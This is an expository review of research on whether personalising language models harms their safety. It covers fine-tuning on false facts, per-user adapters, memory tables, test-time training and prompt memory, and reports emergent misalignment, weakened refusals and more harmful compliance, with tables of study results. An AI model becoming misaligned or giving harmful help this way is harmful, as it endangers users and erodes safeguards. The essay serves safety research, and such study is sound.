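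They then moved to a case much more like updating a memory, in which training changes a single fact. In one dataset, Britain voted to remain in the European Union. In another, Germany never legalised cannabis. For each fact they used 120 questions, some direct and some where the fact matters only in passing, such as a request from a Londoner for help planning a weekend in Paris. They measured surviving belief, which is how strongly the model still represents the old fact as true after training:

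surviving belief = (average probe score of true statements − average probe score of false ones) / standard deviation of scores on unrelated text.

As a made-up example, suppose the true statements score 3 on average, the false ones score −1, and the standard deviation is 2. Surviving belief is then (3 − (−1)) / 2 = 2, which means the model still strongly represents the old fact as true, regardless of what it writes. If training moves the average scores to 1 and 2, surviving belief falls to (1 − 2) / 2 = −0.5, which means the new fact has replaced the old one.

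The main test used twelve facts. Most of the ones the paper names are news events, but others concern Pluto, mitochondria and the largest ocean. Every model asserted its false fact, but the models that kept the most of their original belief were the most misaligned. The correlation was 0.96 on Betley's questions and 0.77 on the other set. The 0.96 appears to leave out Pluto, which caused more misalignment than the surviving belief predicted. With so few data points, all from one original model, the direction of the correlation is more informative than its exact size. Models trained on the true version of each fact were misaligned at the same rate as the original model.

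### The same fact told two ways

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues made two versions of each false dataset. For one, they instructed the model that wrote the answers to base them on a false claim and never admit it was false. For the other, they described a world in which the claim was true, including its consequences, and told the model that it knew the claim was true. They deleted these instructions before fine-tuning, so the training data contained only ordinary questions and answers.

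The coherent story caused less misalignment than the instruction to assert a falsehood for all 12 facts on Betley's questions and for 11 on the other set, where the two versions tied for mitochondria. The gap was widest for Pluto, mitochondria and the largest ocean, and it almost disappeared for facts about Jon Fosse's Nobel Prize and about Colombia and Israel. A user's change of job seems closer to a prize or a diplomatic event than to the size of an ocean, so how an operator words it may matter less than the overall result suggests.

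Checking the training text for harm did not reveal the risk. Llama Guard, a model that screens text for unsafe content, flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact dataset, and GPT-4o flagged at most 1.2%. Both flagged most of the openly bad medical and financial advice, but Llama Guard also flagged nearly half of a set of prudent financial advice.

The effect on refusals was much weaker than the effect on open-ended answers. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested two of the facts on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests. The Brexit model scored 0.042 for harmful answers, against 0.020 for the matching true version, and the cannabis model scored 0.018 against 0.038. All four scores are close to zero, and the differences went in opposite directions. But in their tests, the smaller Qwen2.5-7B lost its refusals after training on even the mildest wrong answers, which fits earlier findings that harmless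 fine-tuning can weaken refusals.

### Is disbelief really the cause?

Other explanations would fit the same data. For example, a model told to mislead wrote the "instructed" answers, which may carry traces of that role that neither people nor filters notice. Wang and colleagues raised this possibility about earlier work on emergent misalignment. They tested it for bad advice with reinforcement learning, in which the model is scored on its own answers and never sees anyone else's, and misalignment still appeared. No one has repeated that check with a single harmless fact.

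Sturgeon and colleagues also found that a model playing a character can state falsehoods without representing them as true. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 on 300 answers in the voice of a historical figure such as Darwin. On a scale where 0 is the model's typical score for false statements and 1 its typical score for true ones, the score for the figure's mistaken beliefs rose by only 0.05. When a user challenged one of these beliefs, the model defended it 14.2% of the time. In an emergently misaligned version of the same model, the score for falsehoods about historical atrocities rose by 0.28, and the model defended false statements 56% of the time.

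Training a model to state things it represents as false is probably not enough to misalign it, because role-play training should then misalign it too. Perhaps the difference is that a role explains the false answers, as does a coherent alternative history, whereas the only obvious explanation for answers written to deceive is that the speaker is a liar. On that reading, the model is again inferring what kind of speaker it is, and if it still represents the answers as false after training, that is a sign of how badly the data fit an honest speaker. This is an inference from the two studies, and neither tested it.

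In Wang and colleagues' GPT-4o experiments, subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, the reverse of the pattern in *Knowingly Wrong*. Some of the difference may come from the grading, because their grader set aside absurd answers as incoherent, and models trained on obvious errors gave more of them.

### How fragile the effect is

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, question how robust these findings are. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. The risky advice misaligned the model, reproducing the basic finding. At first, just 40 safe examples seemed to reverse the misalignment, and the model then resisted becoming misaligned a second time.

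Then they noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, the quick and lasting recovery largely disappeared, and a realigned model could become misaligned again. They also did not find the sudden change in the adapter's weights that earlier work had linked to the onset of misalignment.

Their critique weakens claims about how easily the effect goes away and about its internal signature more than the claim that the effect exists. They tested one model, mainly on one dataset, with eight questions and 50 answers to each. But even a detail as trivial as length can clearly distort a comparison. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that format matters too, since the same content can misalign a model to very different degrees when the prompt changes from a request for advice to a piece of code. *Knowingly Wrong* holds up reasonably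 well against this criticism because its false datasets use the same questions and styles as their true controls.

Rao and colleagues also saw no strong change on StrongREJECT. They concluded that emergent misalignment mainly makes answers to innocent questions harmful and has little effect on answers to harmful questions. A model could therefore pass a refusal test even after it had begun to give dangerous advice to people who asked for ordinary help.

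### What this means for Ines

None of these studies trained a model on a private person's facts, so what follows is inference. Dr. Halloran's name and the allergy contradict nothing the model already believes, so the conflict that *Knowingly Wrong* describes, between a new fact and a surviving belief in the old one, should not arise. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues have no results for this case because they excluded facts on which the model had no prior view, all of them events after its training ended. Training on such facts may still have side effects. A model asked about an unknown user's doctor would normally say that it doesn't know, and training it to name one with confidence goes against that habit. Whether this does any harm is unknown.

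Ines's tram job could conflict with an earlier update that stored "baker", though she could have held the two jobs at different times. Training examples that say she left the bakery last month and now drives a tram give the model a consistent history, whereas examples that insist she has never been a baker would not. An edit with ROME or MEMIT raises a separate worry, because it often changes the answer but leaves the old fact recoverable in the network. This looks like the combination that accompanied misalignment in the fine-tuned Qwen models, but nobody has checked whether an edit has the same effect.

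Reversing one of the model's beliefs is riskier. Suppose Ines thinks the moon landings were faked and wants an assistant that agrees with her. Storing "Ines believes the landings were faked" records something true about her. Training the model to answer history questions as though the landings were faked makes it assert something it represents as false, which is much closer to the Brexit experiment. A memory system that automatically turns conversations into training data could easily confuse the two, since people rarely begin their opinions with "I believe".

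## Are per-user adapters and memory tables safer than edits?

A memory table is probably safer than an edit for requests unrelated to the stored facts, but a per-user adapter probably isn't. A table row affects the model only where certain words occur, while an adapter affects every input. Both judgements rest on tests of ordinary text and factual questions, and nobody seems to have written a user's facts into an adapter or a table and then measured how often the model refuses requests.

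### Why an adapter acts on every input

An adapter adds the term *BAx* to a layer's output. This term is zero only if the input *x* is at right angles to every row of *A*. If *x* pointed in a random direction in a model whose internal vectors have 1,536 numbers, a rank-64 adapter would have about 64/1,536, or 4%, of the squared length of *x* in the space spanned by the rows of *A*. The part of *x* in that space would be about a fifth as long as *x* itself, so the adapter has something to act on whatever the user types.

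Ordinary adapter training measures the loss only on sentences about Ines, so it makes whichever change most easily raises the probability of "Halloran" after "Ines's doctor is", even if that change also affects sentences about France. ROME's formula at least penalises changes to the layer's output for common inputs.

Li compared the two methods in a model with 625 million weights. After Li trained a LoRA on a single fact, the model's activations changed at every word and in every layer after the adapter started to act. They also changed for the unrelated text "The capital of France is". When Li wrote the same fact into a table row, the activations changed only at the words that trigger it.

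### How the model reads a row

An Engram module picks rows by hashing the last two and last three tokens, so an operator can work out in advance which rows any sentence will read. The module joins those rows into one list of numbers, *e*, and computes a gate from it:

α = σ(*h* · *W*ₖ*e* / √*d*).

Here *h* is the model's current description of the token, *d* is the length of that description, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The module rescales *h* and *W*ₖ*e* before computing α, then adds α*W*ᵥ*e* to the token's description. A row that fits the context badly gets a small α, as *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) explains.

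A personal fact stays local because other positions read other rows, which the write doesn't change, not because of the gate. In Li's models, writing a fact raised the gate at its trigger from about 0.02 to 0.99, so the new row opens its own gate. The gates at other positions stayed at 0.03 to 0.04.

When Li ran these experiments, nobody had released a trained model with such a table, so Li trained four small ones. Large models now have these tables. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 196 billion weights in its tables.

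### Twenty invented users

Li's main comparison used the largest of the four models, with 1.22 billion weights, and 20 synthetic users with 34 facts each. For each user, Li trained a rank-64 adapter on the facts and separately wrote the same facts into table rows. Li then measured the average number of bits the model would need to encode each byte of about 262,000 tokens of unrelated web text. Fewer bits per byte means the model predicted the text better.

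The unedited model's loss on unrelated text was 0.730. The adapters raised it by 1.784 on average, more than tripling it, while the table rows raised it by 0.00005. Two repeats with different random seeds gave similar results. Li reports that the adapters made this loss worse for 17 of 20 users, but the smallest rise for any user was 0.44, so it rose for all 20. The 17 seems to be the number of users whose adapters made the model worse at indirect questions, since the same count appears there.

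The evidence that adapters do damage is stronger than the evidence for how much they do. English tokens average about four bytes, so an increase of 1.784 bits per byte is roughly seven bits per token, which multiplies perplexity more than a hundredfold. Anand's cautiously trained LoRA only tripled perplexity after learning 1,000 facts in a model with 7 billion weights. Li argues that the damage comes from how a LoRA stores facts and not from tuning. But in another of Li's tests, a rank-8 adapter recalled 100 facts as well as a rank-64 one did, and in a separate experiment, rank 64 did 2.7 times as much damage to unrelated text as rank 16, so a smaller personal adapter would probably do less harm.

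Damage is also harder to see in stronger models. Li trained personal adapters on four instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, with 3 to 8 billion weights, and asked indirect questions whose answers depend on the user's facts. Average scores rose, and between 0 and 20% of users did worse than with the untouched model, compared with 85% on the small base model. The paper reports only these answers for the four models, so it doesn't show how much their predictions on unrelated text shifted.

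Li's paper also doesn't test refusals. The small models had never been trained to refuse anything, so they had no refusals to lose. The four instruction-tuned models presumably had been, but Li didn't ask them anything harmful. Li also works at Pine AI, a company that builds AI assistants, and is testing his own method. Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison independently.

### Where a row still acts

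A row acts wherever its trigger appears. The module hashes only the last two or three tokens, so "Ines's doctor is" and "My sister's doctor is" probably lead to the same rows. In Li's tests, a fact stored under "My doctor's name is Dr." also completed "My GP is Dr." correctly, because the two prompts have the same ending. That is convenient, but "My dentist is Dr." also has that ending, and only the gate could stop it from getting the same answer.

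The average over unrelated text can hide such cases. An increase of 0.00005 bits per byte over roughly a million bytes adds up to about 50 bits, which could come entirely from ten words that each became 32 times less likely.

The trigger can also appear in a harmful request. Suppose Ines asks for a letter that will frighten her doctor, and the model starts to write one. When the text reaches "my doctor is", the row supplies "Halloran", as it would in a request for an appointment. Exact locality does not prevent this, because the row is designed to respond to that trigger.

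It is unclear whether the row could also make the model less likely to refuse. Chat software usually puts a marker between the user's words and the model's answer, so the trigger is rarely the last thing the model reads before it answers. A row that fires in the middle of a request can still affect the answer, because attention can carry the change into the representation of every later token, including the one from which the model starts its answer. Li found no change at any position outside the trigger, but the stored facts are unfinished sentences such as "My favorite spice is". If the test sentences also ended with the trigger, there were no later words for the change to reach.

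Unrelated phrases can also share a row by accident. *Think Twice* (2026) reports this in two models with about 1.73 million rows per table, trained on 805 billion tokens. Frequent and rare phrases ended up in the same rows, and the models learned to keep their gates nearly closed. For personal facts, the risk from accidental sharing looks small. One fact changes one row in each of 16 tables, and Li's tables have about 50,000 rows each, so an unrelated phrase has about a 0.03% chance of reading any changed row. If it did, it would usually read only one of the 16.

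Exact matching protects other requests, but it can also keep the model from using the allergy when it matters. Li stored pairs of facts such as "my doctor is Patel" and "Patel works at Globex", then asked where the doctor works. The model answered 90.6% of the time when the question ended in the same words as the second fact, but only 12.9% when it had to connect the two facts. With rows alone, it answered 23% of indirect questions, about the same as with no stored facts. If Ines asks what to cook tonight, nothing in her question matches "Ines is allergic to", so the model may well suggest hummus despite her allergy.

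### Tables against edits on the same facts

Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *EngramEdit*, compared tables directly with other ways of changing a fact. They start from the problem that short or common phrases occur in many unrelated inputs, so changing their rows changes other answers. Their method has the model reword each fact several ways, then finds the change to the table's output that would produce the new answer. Finally, it divides that change among the rows with the formula

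*U* = (*A*ᵀ*A* + Λ)⁻¹*A*ᵀ*B*.

Here *A* (a different matrix from the adapter's *A*) records which rows each wording reads, *B* holds the wanted changes, and Λ holds penalties, which are larger for the rows of short or frequent phrases. In a made-up example, one wording reads two rows and needs a total change of 1. If the common phrase's row has a penalty of 0.09 and the rare phrase's row has a penalty of 0.01, the formula changes the common row by about 0.10 and the rare one by about 0.89. Someone else's sentence that contains only the common phrase then gets about a tenth of the change.

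The table shows their results on CounterFact, in per cent. AdaLoRA is a kind of adapter, and MoEEdit is an editing method that changes the model's ordinary weights.

| Method | New fact given | Reworded question | Other facts still right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 9.5 | 11.2 | 86.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 94.9 | 63.6 | 43.8 |
| AdaLoRA | 61.1 | 27.5 | 51.1 |
| MoEEdit | 99.1 | 67.1 | 63.5 |
| Table rows, tuned at every token | 93.9 | 40.7 | 66.6 |
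| Table rows, tuned at the subject only | 99.0 | 59.1 | 85.2 |
| EngramEdit | 99.5 | 97.0 | 85.2 |

This is the best evidence that a memory table does less damage than a weight edit. It is also the best evidence that a table alone doesn't prevent damage, since tuning the rows carelessly did nearly as much as the edit.

On the zsRE questions, however, accuracy on unrelated questions rose from 41.6% in the unedited model to 44.4% after MoEEdit and 46.8% after AdaLoRA, and fell to 38.3% after EngramEdit. Training the ordinary weights on questions may make a model slightly better at answering questions in general, which would hide some damage. Even so, the advantage of tables depends on the test.

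Ines's facts would also be hard to store with this method. Cai and colleagues change the rows that the model reads at the end of the subject's name, so edits for her allergy, doctor and job would all change the same rows, those for phrases like "of Ines". Li avoids this by using the words just before the answer.

### The personalization tax

Work on adapting models to individual preferences measures safety more directly. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, studied reward models, which score answers so that developers can train an assistant to produce higher-scoring ones. They took a reward model already trained for safety and reasoning and fine-tuned a separate copy on each user's choices between pairs of answers. They called any resulting loss of general ability or safety a "personalization tax".

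The table gives safety accuracy, in per cent, on RewardBench, which checks how often a reward model prefers the better of two answers. The pooled model is a single model trained on everyone's choices.

| Preference data | Before | One pooled model | Individual models |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR (summaries rated by people) | 92 | 87 | 93 |
| Personal-LLM (synthetic) | 92 | 83 | 88 |
| P-SOUPS (synthetic) | 92 | 70 | 82 |

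The individual models' safety scores fell by up to 10 points, with losses on two of the three datasets. The pooled model, which isn't personalized, lost more on all three. The abstract attributes up to 20% safety misalignment to personalization, but the individual models' safety scores don't fall that far. The loss seems to come from further training on preferences, whether they belong to one person or to many.

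P-SOUPS users also disagree by design, so the pooled model learned from contradictory choices. It predicted users' preferences with 49% accuracy, no better than guessing, so it is an unusually poor baseline. On TL;DR, the only dataset of real human choices, personal models showed no loss.

These results apply to Ines only indirectly. They concern preferences for short or expert answers, not facts such as an allergy, and the main comparison of methods used at least 1,000 choices. A separate test adapted models to new users with as few as 30 choices, but the reported results cover only how well the models predicted preferences, not their safety. Reward models also only judge answers. An assistant trained with one might inherit the loss of safety, but Dong and colleagues didn't train such an assistant.

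### Harmless training, since 2023

*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites Qi and colleagues (2023) for the finding that fine-tuning on harmless data can undo some of a model's safety training. It also describes later work on which harmless examples do this. One group selected harmless examples that resemble harmful ones in the model's internal representations or gradients, and training on them weakened safety. *Safety Offset Learning* itself rewrites harmless requests until the model refuses them, pairs them with ordinary answers, and studies when the model's new willingness to answer extends to harmful requests.

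A personal adapter could pick up examples like these without anyone intending it. Suppose a pest controller often asks about poisons, and the assistant learns from the conversations in which it eventually helped. The training data would then repeatedly show it answering requests that it had first been inclined to refuse, which wouldn't happen with questions about a harmless topic such as tram timetables.

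Recent experiments confirm that the problem persists in adapters. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) further trained two adapters for the 8-billion-weight Llama-3 model, each already trained for safety in a different way, on 7,473 school mathematics problems. Both then refused fewer of 520 harmful prompts, though the drop was smaller for one. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also found that ordinary LoRA training on mathematics reduced safety substantially, but less than training on harmful data did.

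A small number of personal facts doesn't guarantee a small change to the model, because the system may train on them many times, and each pass changes the weights. Li's personal adapters received at least 1,500 updates, at five times the learning rate of the mathematics run, which received about 700 (three passes through the problems in batches of 32). The comparison is loose because the models and data differ.

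### Sharing most of the adapter

Several designs from 2026 make much smaller changes for each user. Li's full system keeps a user's facts in table rows and adds one shared adapter, trained on ten other users, that teaches the model to reason with such facts. With both parts, the model answered 44% of indirect questions, against 6% with a personal adapter. The rows added no measurable damage, but the shared adapter raised loss on unrelated text by 0.386 bits per byte, about half the unedited model's loss. The full system therefore has side effects, and they are the same for every user.

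In *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?*, Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026) trained adapters for individual users and found that 32 directions learned from some users captured 54 to 68% of the changes in other users' adapters, while random directions captured under 1%. So most of what a personal adapter changes may not be specific to that user.

Their system, LINEUP, learns a bank of shared adapter pieces. A user's history selects some of these, and the current question sets how much weight each gets. The only numbers it trains for each user are a code *c* of eight values, which adjusts the model's internal state:

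*h*′ = *h* + *aVc*.

All users share the matrix *V*, and *a* selects which tokens the correction affects. A private adapter in the same comparison has 4.19 million trainable parameters. LINEUP did best on all twelve measures across six personalization tasks, such as predicting a user's ratings or writing in a user's style. None of the tasks involve harmful requests.

The small code should make LINEUP easier to test for safety. One user's data can move the model only along eight shared directions in each layer, so an operator could check in advance whether moving along them weakens refusals. The shared pieces also need their own check, because a flaw in one could affect every user whose history selects it. Their weights depend partly on the current question, so a harmful request gets a different mixture from a request for recipes.

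### Letting facts fade

Vijayvargiya and Lokesh give each user's adapter something like addresses. For a model with 1.7 billion weights, the adapter has 32 columns in *B*. The system trains only two of them for each fact, and uses only those two when a question about the fact arrives. The columns fade according to

*Bᵢ* ← *Bᵢ* exp(−Δ*t*/τᵢ),

where Δ*t* is the time that has passed and τᵢ, in days, sets the column's lifespan. At the fastest setting, τ = 25, a column loses half its strength in about 17 days. At the slowest, τ = 20,000, that takes 38 years. A second adapter, active for every question, learns to answer "Unknown" when a memory has become too weak.

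Fading could help with safety, because any side effect of a fact should shrink along with the column that holds it. But the second adapter doesn't fade, and it also acts on harmful requests. The main tests used 15 simulated users and measured whether the model recalls facts while they are valid and answers "Unknown" once they expire. They didn't measure refusals.

The test results are worrying for a fact like an allergy. Each fact is stored in two of 32 columns, and 61 of the 496 possible pairs include at least one of the allergy's columns. If the system assigned facts to pairs at random, each new fact would have a 12% chance of landing on one of the allergy's columns and replacing that column's lifespan with its own. After ten new facts, the chance that this had happened at least once would be about 73%. If a passing remark about breakfast landed on one of those columns, the allergy could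 start to fade within weeks.

Vijayvargiya and Lokesh saw this in practice. Their learned system was good at forgetting expired facts, but it recalled only about a third of the long-lived facts that were still true. Reserving a second set of 32 columns for long-lived facts raised recall to about 70% and doubled the storage for each user from 11 to 22 megabytes.

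## What does test-time training do to refusals?

Test-time training usually restores the original weights after each answer, so any side effect should end there, whereas a personal adapter keeps what it has learned. But one study found that the temporary update can lead a model to answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, even when the request is the only text it trains on.

### Training on the request alone

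In the simplest version, the software takes a request *x* and adjusts the weights θ so that the model predicts the words of *x* better. One gradient step is

θ′ = θ + η ∇log *P*_θ(*x*),

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The model then reads *x* again and answers it using θ′. The training text contains no answer, so the model never sees an example of compliance.

Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, tried this on seven open models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion weights. For each of 50 harmful requests, they made a fresh update with 1, 2, 5 or 10 gradient steps. The updated model then wrote ten answers, which a second language model judged. The table shows the percentage of requests that got at least one harmful answer out of ten when the update changed only a LoRA adapter. The averages by number of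 steps are calculated from the paper's results.

| Model | No update | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 10 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Llama3 8B | 2 | 0 | 22 | 22 | 2 |
| Llama3 70B | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8 | 26 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2 | 38 | 16 | 4 | 14 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0 | 16 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 4.0 | 12.9 | 9.7 | 7.4 | 5.7 |
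| Average, second set of 100 requests | 4.7 | 19.6 | 14.7 | 9.7 | 8.6 |

The paper's main result for this test is a rise from 4% to 17%. Llama3 8B went from 2% to 24% when the update changed all its weights.

### How much of the rise is real?

The 17% averages each model's highest result over the four step counts, so it overstates what an operator would see after choosing one step count in advance. Taking the highest of several noisy results would raise the figure even if the update did nothing. If a model's true rate were 4%, the highest of four independent runs on 50 requests would average about 7%. Selection therefore explains some of the rise, but far from all of it.

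Each of the 50 requests is worth 2 percentage points, so small differences mean little. Llama3 70B's best result, 8%, is four requests instead of two. Llama3 8B went from one request to eleven and Qwen2.5 7B from one to nineteen, and these rises are much less likely to be due to chance. Both models also rose on the second set, Llama3 8B from 0% to 24% and Qwen2.5 7B from 6% to 46%. Some of that set's requests come from the same source as the first set, so it isn't a fully independent check.

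Counting a request as answered if any of ten tries succeeds is a strict test. The share of all answers that were harmful is more relevant to a user who asks once. It rose from 1.2% to 8.0% on average, again taking each model's best step count. The harmful answers were also concentrated in certain requests. Qwen2.5 7B's 38% came from 89 harmful answers to 19 requests, so it complied with those 19 about half the time and refused the other 31 every time.

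The two largest models, Qwen3 32B and Llama3 70B, barely changed on either set. On a third set of 48 plain requests about drugs, explosives and other weapons, Qwen3 32B's compliance rose from 10% to between 21% and 25%, depending on the number of steps, while Llama3 70B complied with at most one request. Antonelli and colleagues adapted the update settings from smaller models and didn't tune them for these two, so other settings might have had more effect. Deliberate misuse of test-time training has much larger effects, including on both of these models.

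The settings matter for the smaller models too. Antonelli and colleagues chose them in their experiments on deliberate misuse and reused them here, whereas an operator would choose settings that improve ordinary answers. When they ran the updates through a commercial fine-tuning service with different settings, training on the request alone for 5 or 10 steps produced no harmful answers from Qwen3 8B or from GPT-OSS 120B, a larger open model. This doesn't contradict Qwen3 8B's 16% rate of harmful answers after one step, because its rate in their own runs was only 2% after 5 or 10 steps.

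### Broken answers that look harmful

Repeated training on one short text can damage a model until it produces gibberish or repeats the request. Antonelli and colleagues collected 50 such outputs and added them to a benchmark of 300 answers that people had labelled. Their judge model classified all 50 as harmful, which lowered its accuracy from 91% to 78%.

The judge's accuracy fell by up to 13 points on a test set that the researchers had seeded with broken outputs. The paper describes this as judges overestimating attack success by up to 13 points, but the overestimate in an ordinary experiment depends on how many answers are broken. The published rates already correct for this, because an answer counts as harmful only if a second check also finds it to be a real answer. On the extended benchmark, a version of that check brought the judge's accuracy back to 92.3%.

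The correction may also help explain why more steps often did less damage. If longer training broke more answers, it would have lowered the measured rate without making the model any safer. The researchers also generally used smaller learning rates for longer runs, so the columns of the table differ in more than the number of steps.

### Harmless requests

Antonelli and colleagues also asked the updated models 100 harmless questions on the same topics as the harmful ones. The models refused 14.6% of them on average before the update and between 9.7% and 13.7% afterwards, depending on the number of steps. Llama3 8B changed the most, going from 30% refused to 10% after two steps. Antonelli and colleagues conclude that the models simply become more compliant.

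Qwen2.5 7B, the model whose answers to harmful requests changed most, doesn't fit that description. After one step, it gave harmful answers 22% of the time on the second set, up from 2%, and refused harmless questions 6.8% of the time, up from 2.4%, so it had become worse at telling the two kinds of request apart. This is the pattern that a log-odds test, like the one Anand used for documents, would detect best.

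### Why predicting a question can change the answer

For a small step, a standard approximation gives the effect of the update on any possible answer *y*:

log *P*_θ′(*y* | *x*) − log *P*_θ(*y* | *x*) ≈ η ∇log *P*_θ(*x*) · ∇log *P*_θ(*y* | *x*).

The dot product multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. The answer becomes more likely if the weight changes that help the model predict the question also help it produce that answer. *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar approximation and cites an earlier finding that the dot product is usually zero or positive when an answer matches its question.

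A refusal is also a possible answer, so the update could make it more likely too. The effect on refusals depends on whether refusing or complying gains more probability. Complying could plausibly gain more because a detailed answer shares much of its vocabulary with the request, while "I can't help with that" shares almost none. Neither paper tests this explanation.

Two models can shift equally towards complying even if a test detects a drop in refusals for only one of them. In a made-up example, an update multiplies each model's odds of complying by 7.4. A model that complied 1% of the time would now comply about 7% of the time. A model that complied once in 100,000 tries would now comply about seven times, an increase that a test with 500 answers would almost certainly miss.

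The approximation also suggests why Ines's personal facts should matter less than the study's training text. The study trained its models on each harmful request just before they answered it. A gradient from "I'm allergic to sesame" probably overlaps much less with the gradient of a dangerous answer. But if Ines's assistant trained on every message before replying, and she asked it for something dangerous, her situation would be quite close to the study's, whatever else the assistant knew about her.

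### Designs that keep the update

Some designs treat the updated weights as the model's long-term memory. In the method of Tandon and colleagues, the model updates its weights after each batch of about a thousand tokens, and the updates accumulate. The model would usually start answering a short request before it had trained on it, so the updates that affected whether it refused would come from earlier conversation. The model also trains on its own output once that output fills a batch, so both its refusals and any harmful answers could become training text.

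Tandon and colleagues prepare their model for these updates during its original training, by running the test-time updates on each document and choosing starting weights that predict well afterward. The models that Antonelli and colleagues tested had no such preparation. Preparing a model this way might make its refusals more stable, but only if the training rewarded refusing after an update, and Tandon and colleagues trained only on next-word prediction. Their models, the largest of which had 3 billion weights, had no instruction training, so there were no trained refusals to measure.

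This kind of memory is also poor at storing exact facts. When tested on finding a pass-key hidden in a long text, the model succeeded every time at 8,000 tokens, which is as far back as it can read directly. At 128,000 tokens it succeeded 6% of the time, compared with 99% for a model that can read the whole text. Ines's assistant could therefore lose Dr. Halloran's name while keeping whatever else the update had changed.

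The memory module in Titans has its own small network *M*, which learns to turn keys into values. Behrouz and colleagues update it with

*M*ₜ = (1 − *f*ₜ)*M*ₜ₋₁ + *S*ₜ,

where *S*ₜ combines the latest gradient with a fading trace of earlier ones, and *f*ₜ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the module forgets. The gradient is large when an input is surprising. If *f* averaged 0.0001 per token, to take a made-up figure, about 37% of a change would remain after 10,000 tokens and almost none after 100,000. The network computes *f* from the input, however, and a value near zero would preserve a change for much longer.

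In Titans, only the memory module learns during use, while the attention weights and separate task parameters stay fixed. That may protect refusals stored elsewhere, but the module's output still feeds into the rest of the model. Behrouz and colleagues mention privacy as a drawback of memorising training data. They tested models with 170 to 760 million weights on language modelling, common-sense questions, finding hidden facts, time series and DNA, but not on refusals. A safety test might require rebuilding the system first, since *Titans Revisited* (2025) reports that missing code and vague design details made the original hard to reproduce.

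### Months of one person's conversations

If an operator kept every update instead of restoring the weights, the changes would accumulate. Suppose Ines sends 20 messages a day and the system takes one step for each, or about 3,600 steps in six months. As with the leaks from many edits, the total depends on direction. It would be about 60 times the length of a single step if the steps pointed in random directions, and 3,600 times if they all pointed the same way. Her messages have one author and a few recurring subjects, so the total would probably fall in between. A system that keeps its updates would also use much smaller steps than one that adapts to a single question, so we can't estimate the total by scaling up the figures in the table.

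Feng and colleagues come closest to testing updates that build up. They updated one adapter after each of the first 11 messages in a 12-message session, then discarded it at the end. They used conversations designed to draw out a harmful answer and measured the share that succeeded at least once in ten tries. Across four models with roughly 4 to 8 billion weights, that share was 16 to 31 percentage points higher than with the same messages and no updates.

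The control runs are more relevant to Ines. In them, the model received the same hostile messages but trained on other text, such as ordinary instructions or harmless questions on the same topic. The success rate then differed from the rate without updates by at most 11 points. Most of the added risk therefore came from the text the model trained on, which is reassuring for Ines, whose messages are about trams and dinner. With 100 conversations per model, the remaining gap could be chance or a small effect of updating. The results after eleven updates also may not hold after thousands.

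Some harmless messages may weaken refusals more than others. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) found that when a model is fine-tuned on one task after another, training examples with large gradients pull it back towards its behaviour before safety training, while examples with moderate gradients teach the task with little loss of safety. A memory that learns most from surprising inputs, such as the one in Titans, might favour the riskier examples. This is only an inference, because the study used ordinary fine-tuning, and Titans calculates its gradients from a different loss in a separate module.

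A model can pass a safety test and then fail after a harmless update, so testing it once before any updates isn't enough. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026), researchers deliberately trained a model with 3 billion weights to be fragile in this way. Its safety scores dropped after a single update on harmless data and were still much lower after hundreds of steps. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens to models that weren't trained to be fragile.

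A search of preprints found no study that measures refusals over months of one user's conversations, though one may exist. Antonelli and colleagues propose a detector for harmful updates, but they tested it on separate requests, each starting from the original weights. To measure the long-term effect directly, researchers could replay several thousand messages from simulated users and record the refusal rate every few hundred updates. They could also train a second copy on the same messages but restore its original weights after each answer, which would separate the effect of accumulated updates from that of the latest one.

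## Does keeping memories in the prompt avoid the problem?

Keeping a user's facts as notes in the prompt can cause similar harm, even though the model's weights don't change. In several recent tests, models answered more harmful requests when their prompts included notes about a user's everyday life. They also agreed more readily with users' mistakes.

### Harmful requests with and without notes

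*When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo et al., 2026) introduces PS-Bench, a benchmark that compares assistants with and without memory. It uses the conversation histories of ten invented people, which cover hobbies, work, pets and plans. Five memory systems each turned these histories into notes and fetched three notes for every request.

There were 750 requests, 50 about privacy and 100 in each of seven other categories, such as hate speech, self-harm and financial crime. The models without memory got the same prompt template without the notes. An automatic judge counted an answer as harmful if it accepted the request's premise and gave usable help. The judge agreed with human annotators on 96.3% of 160 sampled answers.

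The table shows the percentage of harmful answers, averaged over the eight categories and, for the memory systems, the ten people.

| Model | No memory | Mem0 | A-Mem | MemOS | MemU | LD-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5 | 27.1 | 24.5 | 28.1 | 29.3 | 28.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1 | 26.8 | 29.7 | 28.7 | 28.5 | 28.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8 | 19.9 | 20.9 | 23.2 | 24.9 | 23.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6 | 14.0 | 22.2 | 18.5 | 20.6 | 15.3 |
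| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0 | 21.4 | 28.6 | 26.2 | 28.7 | 30.9 |

The rate of harmful answers rose in all 25 combinations, by between 4 and 22 percentage points. On self-harm requests alone, the rate for DeepSeek-V3.2 with A-Mem rose from 1% to 39.8%.

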